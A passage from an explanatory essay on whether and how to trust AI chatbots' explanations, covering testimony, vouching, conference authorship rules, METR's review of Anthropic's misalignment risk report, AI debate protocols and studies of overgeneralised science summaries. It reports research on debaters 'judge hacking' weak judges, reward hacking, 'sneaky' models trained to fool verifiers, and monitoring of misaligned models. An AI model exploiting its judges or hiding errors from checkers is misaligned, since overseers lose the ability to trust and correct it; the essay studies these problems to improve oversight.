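He concludes that the familiar methods don't justify trusting chatbots, and that anyone who does trust one should be able to explain clearly why. He doesn't claim to have proved that nobody should ever believe a chatbot, since there may be other methods and readers can combine these five.

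### What survives in newer systems

Magnus finished revising the paper in May 2024, and his tests used ChatGPT 3.5. A chatbot can now search a legal database and link to the judgment it cites. It can also run the founder's program and use the error message, or submit a proof to a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. In these cases, part of the answer depends on something other than patterns in text, such as whether the founder's program crashes.

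Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its researchers used one of its Claude models to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. According to Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys and signs messages. The attack was new, so a model of what people say about HAWK can't easily explain how Claude found it.

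So the premise that a chatbot has only a model of discourse no longer supports much. The inference from it was doubtful anyway, since we trust thermometers, which have no concern for truth, and Magnus himself is happy to believe a retailer's website when it lists a product as out of stock. Indifference to truth is a bad sign in a person because little else keeps a careless speaker's words in line with the facts, but a reliabilist would point out that design and testing can keep a machine's output accurate.

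His point about style holds up better, since fluency still doesn't help a reader spot errors. The lawyer's mistake is also still possible, because "I checked the database" is good evidence only if the system did check, and a reader who never opens the link won't find out whether it did. Companies still change their models between conversations, so last spring's error rate may not apply today.

Magnus asks why anyone would add a chatbot to traditional sources, and non-experts have a good reason to do so. The patient can't work through the trial report by herself, but she can ask the chatbot where the report gives the age limit and then read that sentence.

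Becoming more capable doesn't make a chatbot accountable. Even if it can prove theorems, it has no licence to lose. The argument from accountability therefore doesn't weaken as the systems become more accurate, though readers may have less need for someone to answer for the claims.

### Testifying and justifying belief

Even if AI cannot testify, its output may still justify belief. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony" because nobody is making a statement. But Freiman reports that Fricker thinks a traveller who discovers this still has her basis for believing what she hears. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, similarly takes the reliabilist position that an AI system needs neither intentions nor an understanding of truth to give justified outputs.

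The source need not even be very reliable if the reader is good at filtering. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, supposes that an AI's statements are true with probability *a*. A reader accepts true statements with probability *b* and ignores false ones with the same probability. The chance that a statement she accepts is true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%, the result is about 93%. Iizuka offers this as a possibility and says that only experiments can show how well people filter AI output.

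The formula gives a worse result for a reader who can't judge the work. If she does no better than a coin toss, so that *b* is 50%, the chance stays at 60%. If the AI's errors are more convincing than its correct answers and *b* falls to 40%, the chance drops to 50%, and she would do better to accept everything. Training a model to win readers' approval could make its errors that convincing.

Sincerity also matters in practice because it rules out speakers who know the truth and say something else. Álvarez and Espinosa cite Bernard Williams's 1973 argument that a machine cannot be insincere, because a mismatch between its internal state and its output would just be a breakdown. Even if Williams was right, the company that trains a chatbot has interests and can shape the chatbot's output.

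### Experts whose interests differ from the hearer's

Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, uses "strategic expertise" for situations in which an expert knows far more than the hearer, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give the hearer some reason for doubt. Patients, clients and car owners are often in this position. Guerrero complains that philosophers have mostly studied cases like that of a stranger giving directions, who has little reason to mislead anyone. A default right to believe such strangers does not extend to salespeople, and Guerrero compares testimony in strategic settings to perception in a house of mirrors.

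He separates four questions that a non-expert may need to answer: whether a person is an expert, whether she is more of an expert than someone else, whether she believes what she is saying, and whether a particular statement is likely to be accurate. Credentials help somewhat with the first two and very little with the third. Disclosing conflicts of interest helps less than one might hope, because everybody already knows that sellers have an interest in making the sale.

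Guerrero puts more weight on records, and he distinguishes a record of success from a record of integrity. An expert may usually be right and still have a history of hiding unfavourable results, refusing to let other experts assess her work, or claiming expertise outside her field. He proposes a public database of both kinds of record. He also recommends giving experts a stake in the outcome where possible. For example, officials who had to prepare a Chinese airline's computers for the year 2000 were on a flight when the new year began.

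An AI company and its customers fit Guerrero's description, because the company knows much more about its chatbot than they do and wants them to keep paying. The founder should therefore trust a company's assurance that its chatbot writes safe code no more than a mechanic's assurance that he is honest.

### Getting someone to vouch

Freiman traces responsibility to the people and institutions behind the machine, just as trusting a bridge amounts to trusting the people who built and maintain it. He acknowledges the difficulty of "many hands". Some people collected the training data, others trained the model and others built the product, and when an answer is wrong it may be impossible to say who is at fault. A reader is better off if one identifiable person or organisation takes responsibility for the particular claim.

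Suppose the founder asks a security engineer to sign a statement that his booking system is safe. She gains *g* by signing. If the system is unsafe, there is a probability *d* that this comes to light, and she then loses *l*. If she thinks the system is safe with probability *p*, signing is worth her while only if *g* is greater than (1 − *p*)*dl*, or

*p* > 1 − *g*/(*dl*).

If her loss would be 20 times her gain and every flaw comes to light, the founder can infer from her signature that she thinks the chance of safety is above 95%. If only one flaw in four comes to light, he can infer only that she thinks it is above 80%. So he should ask how a flaw would come to light, as well as what she would lose.

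An honest engineer may hold herself to a higher standard than the formula requires. The penalty gives the founder evidence that the engineer is sincere, but he needs separate evidence that she is competent, because an incompetent engineer may be sincerely 99% sure and wrong.

### Authors who have to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 to make authors answer for work that AI helped produce. The organisers observe in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions or more, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and worried about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

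STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the submission. Authors must post their papers publicly under their own names and disclose any substantive use of AI. They must also submit a 20-to-30-minute video in which a listed author appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has similar rules for 2027. According to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026), authors may use AI to create content if they disclose it, but they remain fully responsible, and an AI cannot be an author.

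When the schoolteacher reads an AI's account of a paper submitted to STOC, she can't check it against the video, because the organisers won't publish it, but she has reason to think that a named person was prepared to explain the proof to experts. That is some evidence that the proof is right, since people who try to explain an argument often notice where it fails. It is not strong evidence, because an author can give a clear talk about a proof with a subtle gap. If the committee accepts the paper, she will also know that reviewers thought well of it. The risk that an error will be exposed also depends on the result, since many specialists will check a solution to a famous problem, but an error in a minor paper could go unnoticed for years.

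None of this shows that the AI's account of the paper is accurate. The authors answer for what they wrote, but the AI may have misreported it.

### A review that depends on unpublished evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and kept a fuller version private. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought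 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An outsider who had read only the public version would have missed that last point, so the review gives outsiders the judgment of competent people who saw more. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could notice weak arguments in the report, but if Anthropic had misreported its own data, they would have had little chance of discovering it.

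Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions before publication, but outsiders have to take METR's word for this. An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation has a reason not to offend it, so METR's criticisms deserve more credence than its agreement.

The terms had improved by November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the same report. The reviewers had extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. They also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether their findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A reader who will never see that material can then at least find out whether the conclusions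 depend on it.

### A discovery with its methods withheld

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

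When Anthropic published its attack on HAWK in July, outsiders could run the code themselves. In December they had only the word of companies that benefit when people think their models are powerful.

There is still good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist. Both companies are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, which they had not planned to do for several years. Like the airline officials' flight, this suggests that they believe what they are saying. The US government also referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on 2 December, so if the claim is false, the government's experts were either fooled or involved. The announcement is close to an independent check if government mathematicians worked through the findings, but it adds little if they accepted the companies' account.

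The reassurance that there is no immediate threat has weaker support. It depends on a judgment about who else might find the same weaknesses and how soon. The companies and the government would also both have reason to avoid a panic even if they were worried. The official notices differed in tone, too. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement it issued with two other agencies that day found no immediate and widespread threat.

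The founder can ask the company that processes his card payments when it will finish moving to the newer standards, without first deciding which notice to believe. Asking takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if he thinks the danger is small.

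## The view that readers should trust only what they can test

The founder will have to trust whatever the payment company replies, without being able to check it. On the strictest view of trust, readers should believe an AI explanation only as far as they can test it, regardless of the system's record or who vouches for it. An explanation is then worth having if it makes checking the work take less effort than redoing it.

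### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's advice. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, she has to solve the maze herself to check. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

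Patients can rarely use the reasons given for a diagnosis to check it. Suppose an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights the area that most influenced its answer. The patient can see the area, but she can't tell from the highlighting whether it is cancer. Occasionally the highlighting exposes a mistake, for example if the area lies outside the lung. Even then, the diagnosis could be right for some other reason, and someone would have to read the scan again.

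Computer scientists call problems NP if their solutions are easy to check, however hard they are to find. Fok and Weld compare the maze to these problems, though checking a path can't show that the maze has no solution, even if that path runs through a wall. A small change to the question can also make the explanation useless. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them doesn't show how far away the other two are.

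Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. By their classification, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

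Iizuka's point that good filtering can make up for an unreliable source holds even when the source is usually wrong, if the reader can check every answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who can correctly label 80% of a set of pictures gets advice from an AI that is right about only 10%. She can always tell when the AI is right, so she accepts those answers and labels the rest herself, getting 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, right. If she judged the AI by its track record alone, she would ignore it and get 80% right.

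The explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. If an AI tells the founder that changing one digit in a web address brings up a stranger's card details, he can try it. If the details appear, his program is unsafe, whether the AI found the flaw by analysis or by luck. If they don't, he has ruled out one leak. No single demonstration would show that the program is safe, whereas a single drawn path shows that a maze has a solution.

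How much a cheaper check is worth depends on the stakes. Suppose launching now would earn the founder £4,000, a leak would leave him with a net loss of £76,000, and he is 90% sure the program is safe. Launching unchecked would lose him £4,000 on average. If an engineer can catch any flaw, he launches only when the program passes, which is worth £3,600 on average before he pays her. If she charges £2,000 to read the whole program, he comes out £1,600 ahead. If the AI's explanation lets her do the same check for £500, he comes out £3,100 ahead. This gain depends on the cheaper check catching the same flaws. If the explanation directs her only to the forty lines that handle payments and the flaw is in the code that resets passwords, she will miss it.

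Fok and Weld accept that people should sometimes rely on advice they can't verify. They think a person who is right 60% of the time should take the answer of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. A reliabilist could accept their thesis, which is about what an explanation adds to the answer.

### Judging the argument or the arguer

Readers who can't test the work may still be able to test the argument for it. Goldman distinguished two ways an expert's argument can justify a novice's belief. In one, direct justification, the novice has good reason to believe the premises and to think they support the conclusion. The patient has this kind of justification once she has found the age limit in the trial report and seen why the result may not hold for a 78-year-old.

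Most expert arguments contain premises a novice can't assess, such as a claim that the statistical method suited the data. Often she also can't tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Goldman thought she might then rely on indirect justification, which comes from watching how a dispute goes. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never answers back. The novice can't tell whether the answers are any good, but the first expert's greater expertise may best explain the pattern, and the better expert is more likely to be right.

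The strength of this evidence depends on how often the wrong side would do equally well. If the right side silences its opponent in 60% of disputes and the wrong side does so in 20%, a novice who started at even odds should be 75% confident that the winner is right. If both sides do so in 40% of disputes, her confidence should stay at 50%.

Goldman put less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert responds, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Speed and fluency are almost useless for judging chatbots, whose wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. A reader of one AI explanation also has no dispute to watch unless she arranges one.

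### The charge of trespassing

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't do what Goldman asks of them. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts settle questions outside their field by assessing the evidence themselves, as when a virologist decides whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its economic costs. Trespassers are usually unreliable, despite their training. Levy thinks a novice who judges between experts does much the same thing with less training, and that people who learn a judgment was formed this way have a reason to stop relying on it.

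The objection applies to both kinds of justification. Judging the arguments directly takes much of the expertise a novice lacks. Judging them indirectly also takes expertise, because she would have to distinguish a sound rebuttal from one that merely sounds convincing. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's, but thinks the criteria only extend trust from sources people already trust to new ones. If the patient trusts her pharmacist, she can reasonably trust a website the pharmacist recommends, but the criteria won't help her if she has no idea whom to trust.

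Levy is persuasive about disputes such as those over climate science, in which one side may be trying to confuse outsiders. His argument is much weaker when the check needs no expertise. The founder doesn't need to know computer science to notice a stranger's card details on his screen, but he would be judging beyond his expertise if he read the AI's account of its encryption and declared it sound. So a novice should ask what knowledge a particular check requires. Levy also concedes in a footnote that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out.

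### Letting an opponent find the weak step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to exploit that difference when the work is too large for anyone to check. Two AI systems, each trained to win, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave more true and useful information. Each system can attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the dispute narrows to something the judge can settle without examining the whole argument.

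One of their examples is counting prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong, and the other debater, Bob, picks a half with a wrong figure. Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

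| Numbers in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 48 to 55 | 2 | 1 |
| 48 to 51 | 1 | 0 |
| 48 and 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

After six rounds, Alice is committed to the claim that 49 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 7. The judge has checked six additions and one number, without counting the primes. A dispute over all the numbers below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) would take only 40 rounds. If Alice had given the right total and the right figure for every half, Bob could not have won.

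*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dispute about software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second objects to a step that uses a library (a package of ready-made code), and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version. A judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program, and the founder could too, with a little help.

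Irving and colleagues used computational complexity theory to estimate which problems the method might handle. A single explanation that the judge can check quickly, like the path through the maze, is enough for problems in NP. If the debaters play perfectly and harder questions get more rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long the computer takes. They called this an analogy and didn't expect real systems to handle every problem in PSPACE.

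Irving and colleagues wrote that debate works with human judges only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" on the questions at issue. In their example, the judge can't see a photograph of a cat, and one debater insists that it shows a dog. The honest debater points to the cat's green eye. The liar says that it is a blade of grass, and the honest debater replies that grass would continue above and below that spot. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and eventually the honest debater can reveal a pixel that contradicts one of the lies. This works only if the judge can see some of the facts. They point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. If the dispute about the patient's drug depends on records that the company won't release, a debate can't settle it.

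The schoolteacher would face a different difficulty, which is judging an argument whose terms are unfamiliar. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is on page 1729. The dispute might come down to whether one short statement follows from three others, all containing terms the judge doesn't know. Someone with basic mathematics might be able to judge that, since an inference can be valid whatever its terms mean. Alice also can't keep changing her objection, because she has said where the first mistake is. But Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking statements they don't understand.

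### Flaws that neither side can find

In the dispute about primes, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that people debating physics problems often can't tell which part of an argument is wrong. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

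One example of an argument whose error is hard to locate uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater can say that the number has no prime factor below some chosen value and none above it. One of the two statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then claim that the honest argument also contains a wrong step that nobody can identify.

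Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest ones had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest debater can build a similar argument without knowing where the flaw is. She picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports her answer, and repeats.

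Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a 1,000-step argument is sound and that it has exactly one bad step. If she checks 50 steps and finds them all correct, her confidence that it is sound should rise only from 50% to about 51%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

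Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had addressed a related weakness in the original theory, which assumed that an honest debater could carry out an astronomically long computation. In their version, the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater who uses far more, but the debaters must write out the full argument in a form people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own version is short. Breaking the argument into pieces and examining only some of them would save effort, but obfuscated arguments arise under that approach.

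### Giving odds on each step

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to say which is false. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until a person can judge what remains. Alice scores according to how far off Bob's estimate was, provided she named the right direction.

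Suppose Alice's argument rests on five claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, but he can also say that they aren't all true, so he still rejects her conclusion. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 80% is too low, she gains 20 points in four cases out of five and loses 80 in the fifth, for an average of zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high, so she can't gain from a flaw that she can't locate.

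Some honest arguments can lose, because Bob can also express doubts about every step of a sound argument. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if she can answer every question that arises and her argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about the steps add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each step has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of changing, for some modest number *ρ*.

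Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 40 out of 60 do, ten of the 40 would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 0.4, so the chance that ten are wrong is at most 0.4/10, or 4%, even if the errors are linked. Here *ρ* is 4. In an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 100, because exactly one step might be wrong, and each step might be equally likely to be the wrong one. The protocol can't distinguish an honest argument of this kind from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Mathematical proofs often have this structure, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving them to a proof checker and using debate for less exact claims.

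Safety doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable. For any dishonest Alice, there is provably a Bob who beats her on average with not much more computation than she uses. But the proof's method of constructing him requires the true answers, so training would have to find him in some other way. Because the result concerns average scores over many questions, it gives AI systems an incentive to answer correctly in most cases but doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right about the founder's program.

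Their own proof also shows how easily people can miss a flaw. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the six co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Judges with predictable weaknesses

An opponent who can find the flaw still has to convince the judge that it is one. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers judges who make the same mistakes repeatedly. If a judge answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly, debaters trained to win may learn to steer every dispute towards the other 1%, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary questions is then a poor guide to how good the verdicts are. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call exploiting a judge's biases in this way "judge hacking" in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models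 Do Not*, though debate made human judges more accurate in their experiments.

UK AISI's post suggests letting Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice could then win only with an argument that would survive that many mistakes. But the proposal has to specify which set of questions the fraction is taken from. If it means 1% of the questions people normally meet, clever debaters might find all the questions they need within that 1%. If it means 1% of the questions that debates end on, we can't simply assume that judges are right about the other 99%.

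*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which a weaker AI model acted as the judge, concludes that debaters will exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in the experiments, but a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI systems that do safety research. If people train these systems on reviewers' approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

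### Training models to be easier to check

A developer can also train a model to write answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. They trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write incorrect solutions that would fool it. Over repeated rounds of training, the helpful model became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

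They then gave the solutions to people with limited time. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful model's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky model's. The first result shows that writing for a small verifier can also make solutions clearer to humans. The second shows that training can make wrong answers harder to spot. A reader who sees only a clear, confident solution can't tell which kind of training produced it.

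Training for clarity can also make a model less accurate, an effect that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. Because the first model's answer stays fixed, the translator can't make it less accurate. In theory, the translator's best strategy is to produce a version that is both checkable and faithful to the original. In the experiments, the solutions became clearer with no loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves measuring how much the translations help human readers to future studies.

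## Whether AI explanations say what the work says

A clear summary won't help the patient if it gives a different result from the trial report. Researchers can measure how often this happens by comparing summaries of published studies with the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee did this with 4,900 summaries from ten language models in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They looked for overgeneralisation, where a summary's conclusions are broader than those in the original text.

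### Three ways to broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee counted three kinds of change. The first turns a claim about a particular group or number into a generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a limiting word such as "some" or "most" ("aspirin relieves headaches"). The second changes a result from the past tense to the present, which suggests that it holds beyond the people in the study. The third turns a description into advice.

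Suppose the patient's trial report contains the finding in the first row below. Each later row makes one more change.

| Change | Wording |
|---|---|
| None | Among adults aged 40 to 64, blood pressure returned to normal within 12 weeks in 58% of those who took the drug and 41% of those who took a placebo. |
| Past to present | Among adults aged 40 to 64, blood pressure returns to normal within 12 weeks in 58% of those who take the drug and 41% of those who take a placebo. |
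| Specific to generic | The drug brings adults' blood pressure back to normal. |
| Description to advice | Adults with high blood pressure should take the drug. |

The patient, who is 78, can still see from the second version that the trial included nobody her age. The third leaves that out, and also omits that only 17 more people in every 100 improved on the drug than on the placebo. The fourth contains a recommendation that the investigators never made. None of the versions contains an invented study or a wrong number, so she would have no obvious reason to be suspicious.

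### How often models broadened the findings

Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles. Two coders marked a text as generalised if its conclusions showed any of the three features. A third coder, who didn't know which texts came from AI, classified a sample of 100 texts and largely agreed with them.

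Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. The summaries of those abstracts varied widely between models:

| Model | Generalised, simple request | Generalised, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

These totals understate how often ChatGPT-4o changed a conclusion. Only 80 abstracts had a restricted conclusion that it could broaden, and it broadened 48 of them, or 60%. When Peters and Chin-Yee told it not to introduce inaccuracies, it broadened 61, or 76%. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might backfire, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they haven't tested this. The patient can't assume that asking for accuracy will get her a more accurate summary.

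Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Claude did better than most of the other models, but the lack of a significant difference is weak reassurance because Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 of the medical conclusions and narrowed only two. If it had been equally likely to broaden or narrow a conclusion, a split at least that lopsided towards broadening would occur about once in 56,000 tries.

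They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. If half the summaries were generalised at 0.7, about 19% would be generalised at 0. This helps programmers more than the patient, because many chat applications don't let users change the temperature.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the AI summaries with medical experts' summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more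 likely", and the paper uses similar wording, but 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained generalised conclusions, for example, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives a probability of about 55%, which is 2.7 times the experts' 20%.

Experts writing for doctors also set a high standard for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate. If the patient would otherwise read a newspaper story based on a press release, the comparison with Journal Watch doesn't show whether the chatbot or the story is more faithful.

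### When broader wording is an error

The patient's chain from trial to belief assumed a 90% chance that the summary was faithful. If every broadened conclusion counted as unfaithful, ChatGPT-4o's record in summarizing restricted conclusions would lower that chance to 40%, and the chance that all three links held from 77% to about 34%. But some broadened conclusions are harmless.

Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from an abstract's wording without establishing which departures were exaggerations. Abstracts are short and cautious, and people often read a summary to find out what the results mean. The study would count a summary against the model even if it drew a reasonable inference.

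Some of the published examples support Grawitch. One abstract stated that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers, and DeepSeek changed "was" to "is", which would leave few readers worse off. In another case, the investigators concluded that a procedure for restoring blood flow to the leg was safe and could be performed successfully in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek called it a safe and effective treatment. A patient might well choose an operation because of the word "effective", but each change counts as one overgeneralisation.

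Peters and Chin-Yee accept that scientists need to generalise and that the public wants to know what results mean for them now. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one, so broadening the conclusion is a fault even if the broader claim is true. Peters told Live Science that generalisation can seem harmless or helpful until it turns out to have changed what the research meant.

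Their reply is right about fidelity but doesn't settle whether the broader claim is correct. A summary could also satisfy Grawitch if it gave the finding with its limits and then labelled any wider conclusion as the AI's own inference. The patient could take that inference to her doctor. The harm from an unlabelled inference depends on the reader, since leaving out the age limit could mislead a 78-year-old but would matter little to a 50-year-old.

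Grawitch also argues that papers' discussion sections routinely generalise well beyond the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, found nearly the opposite. Thelwall had GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. In six journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections, and Grawitch was thinking especially of the social sciences.

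All eight journals had the same publisher. No human rated the claims, because Thelwall wanted to know how a language model would interpret them. The result matters because a model that can't get past a journal's paywall may have only the abstract. Its summary could then match the abstract exactly and still be too confident about the study.

### Overstatement that begins with the authors

The abstract may misrepresent the trial. *Spin* means presenting results in a way that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), manual audits have found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts for trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. A faithful summary of such an abstract passes the spin on to the patient. She would do better to ask what outcome the investigators designed the trial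 to measure and what the result was for that outcome.

In Peters and Chin-Yee's baseline, 108 of the 200 abstracts already had generalised conclusions. Only 20 of those were medical, and the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals. The models had little room to broaden the conclusions of the multidisciplinary abstracts, which is one reason the medical results are more informative.

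Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* (2022) that scientists generalise automatically and often don't notice that their evidence is too weak. Language models may have learned this habit from scientists' writing, as Chin-Yee suggested in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. But Peters added that many of the models' summaries contained broad claims that were missing from the originals, so the models did more than copy the text. Training on users' approval may also have contributed.

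Research on AI has the same weakness. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts about AI evaluations generalize from results on particular models to "AI" as a whole. For example, a headline might read "AI fails at diagnosis" when the researchers tested only one small model with its reasoning mode off. Anyone who cites Peters and Chin-Yee as proof that "AI exaggerates science" makes the same mistake, because Claude did much better than LLaMA.

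### The same sentence, read differently

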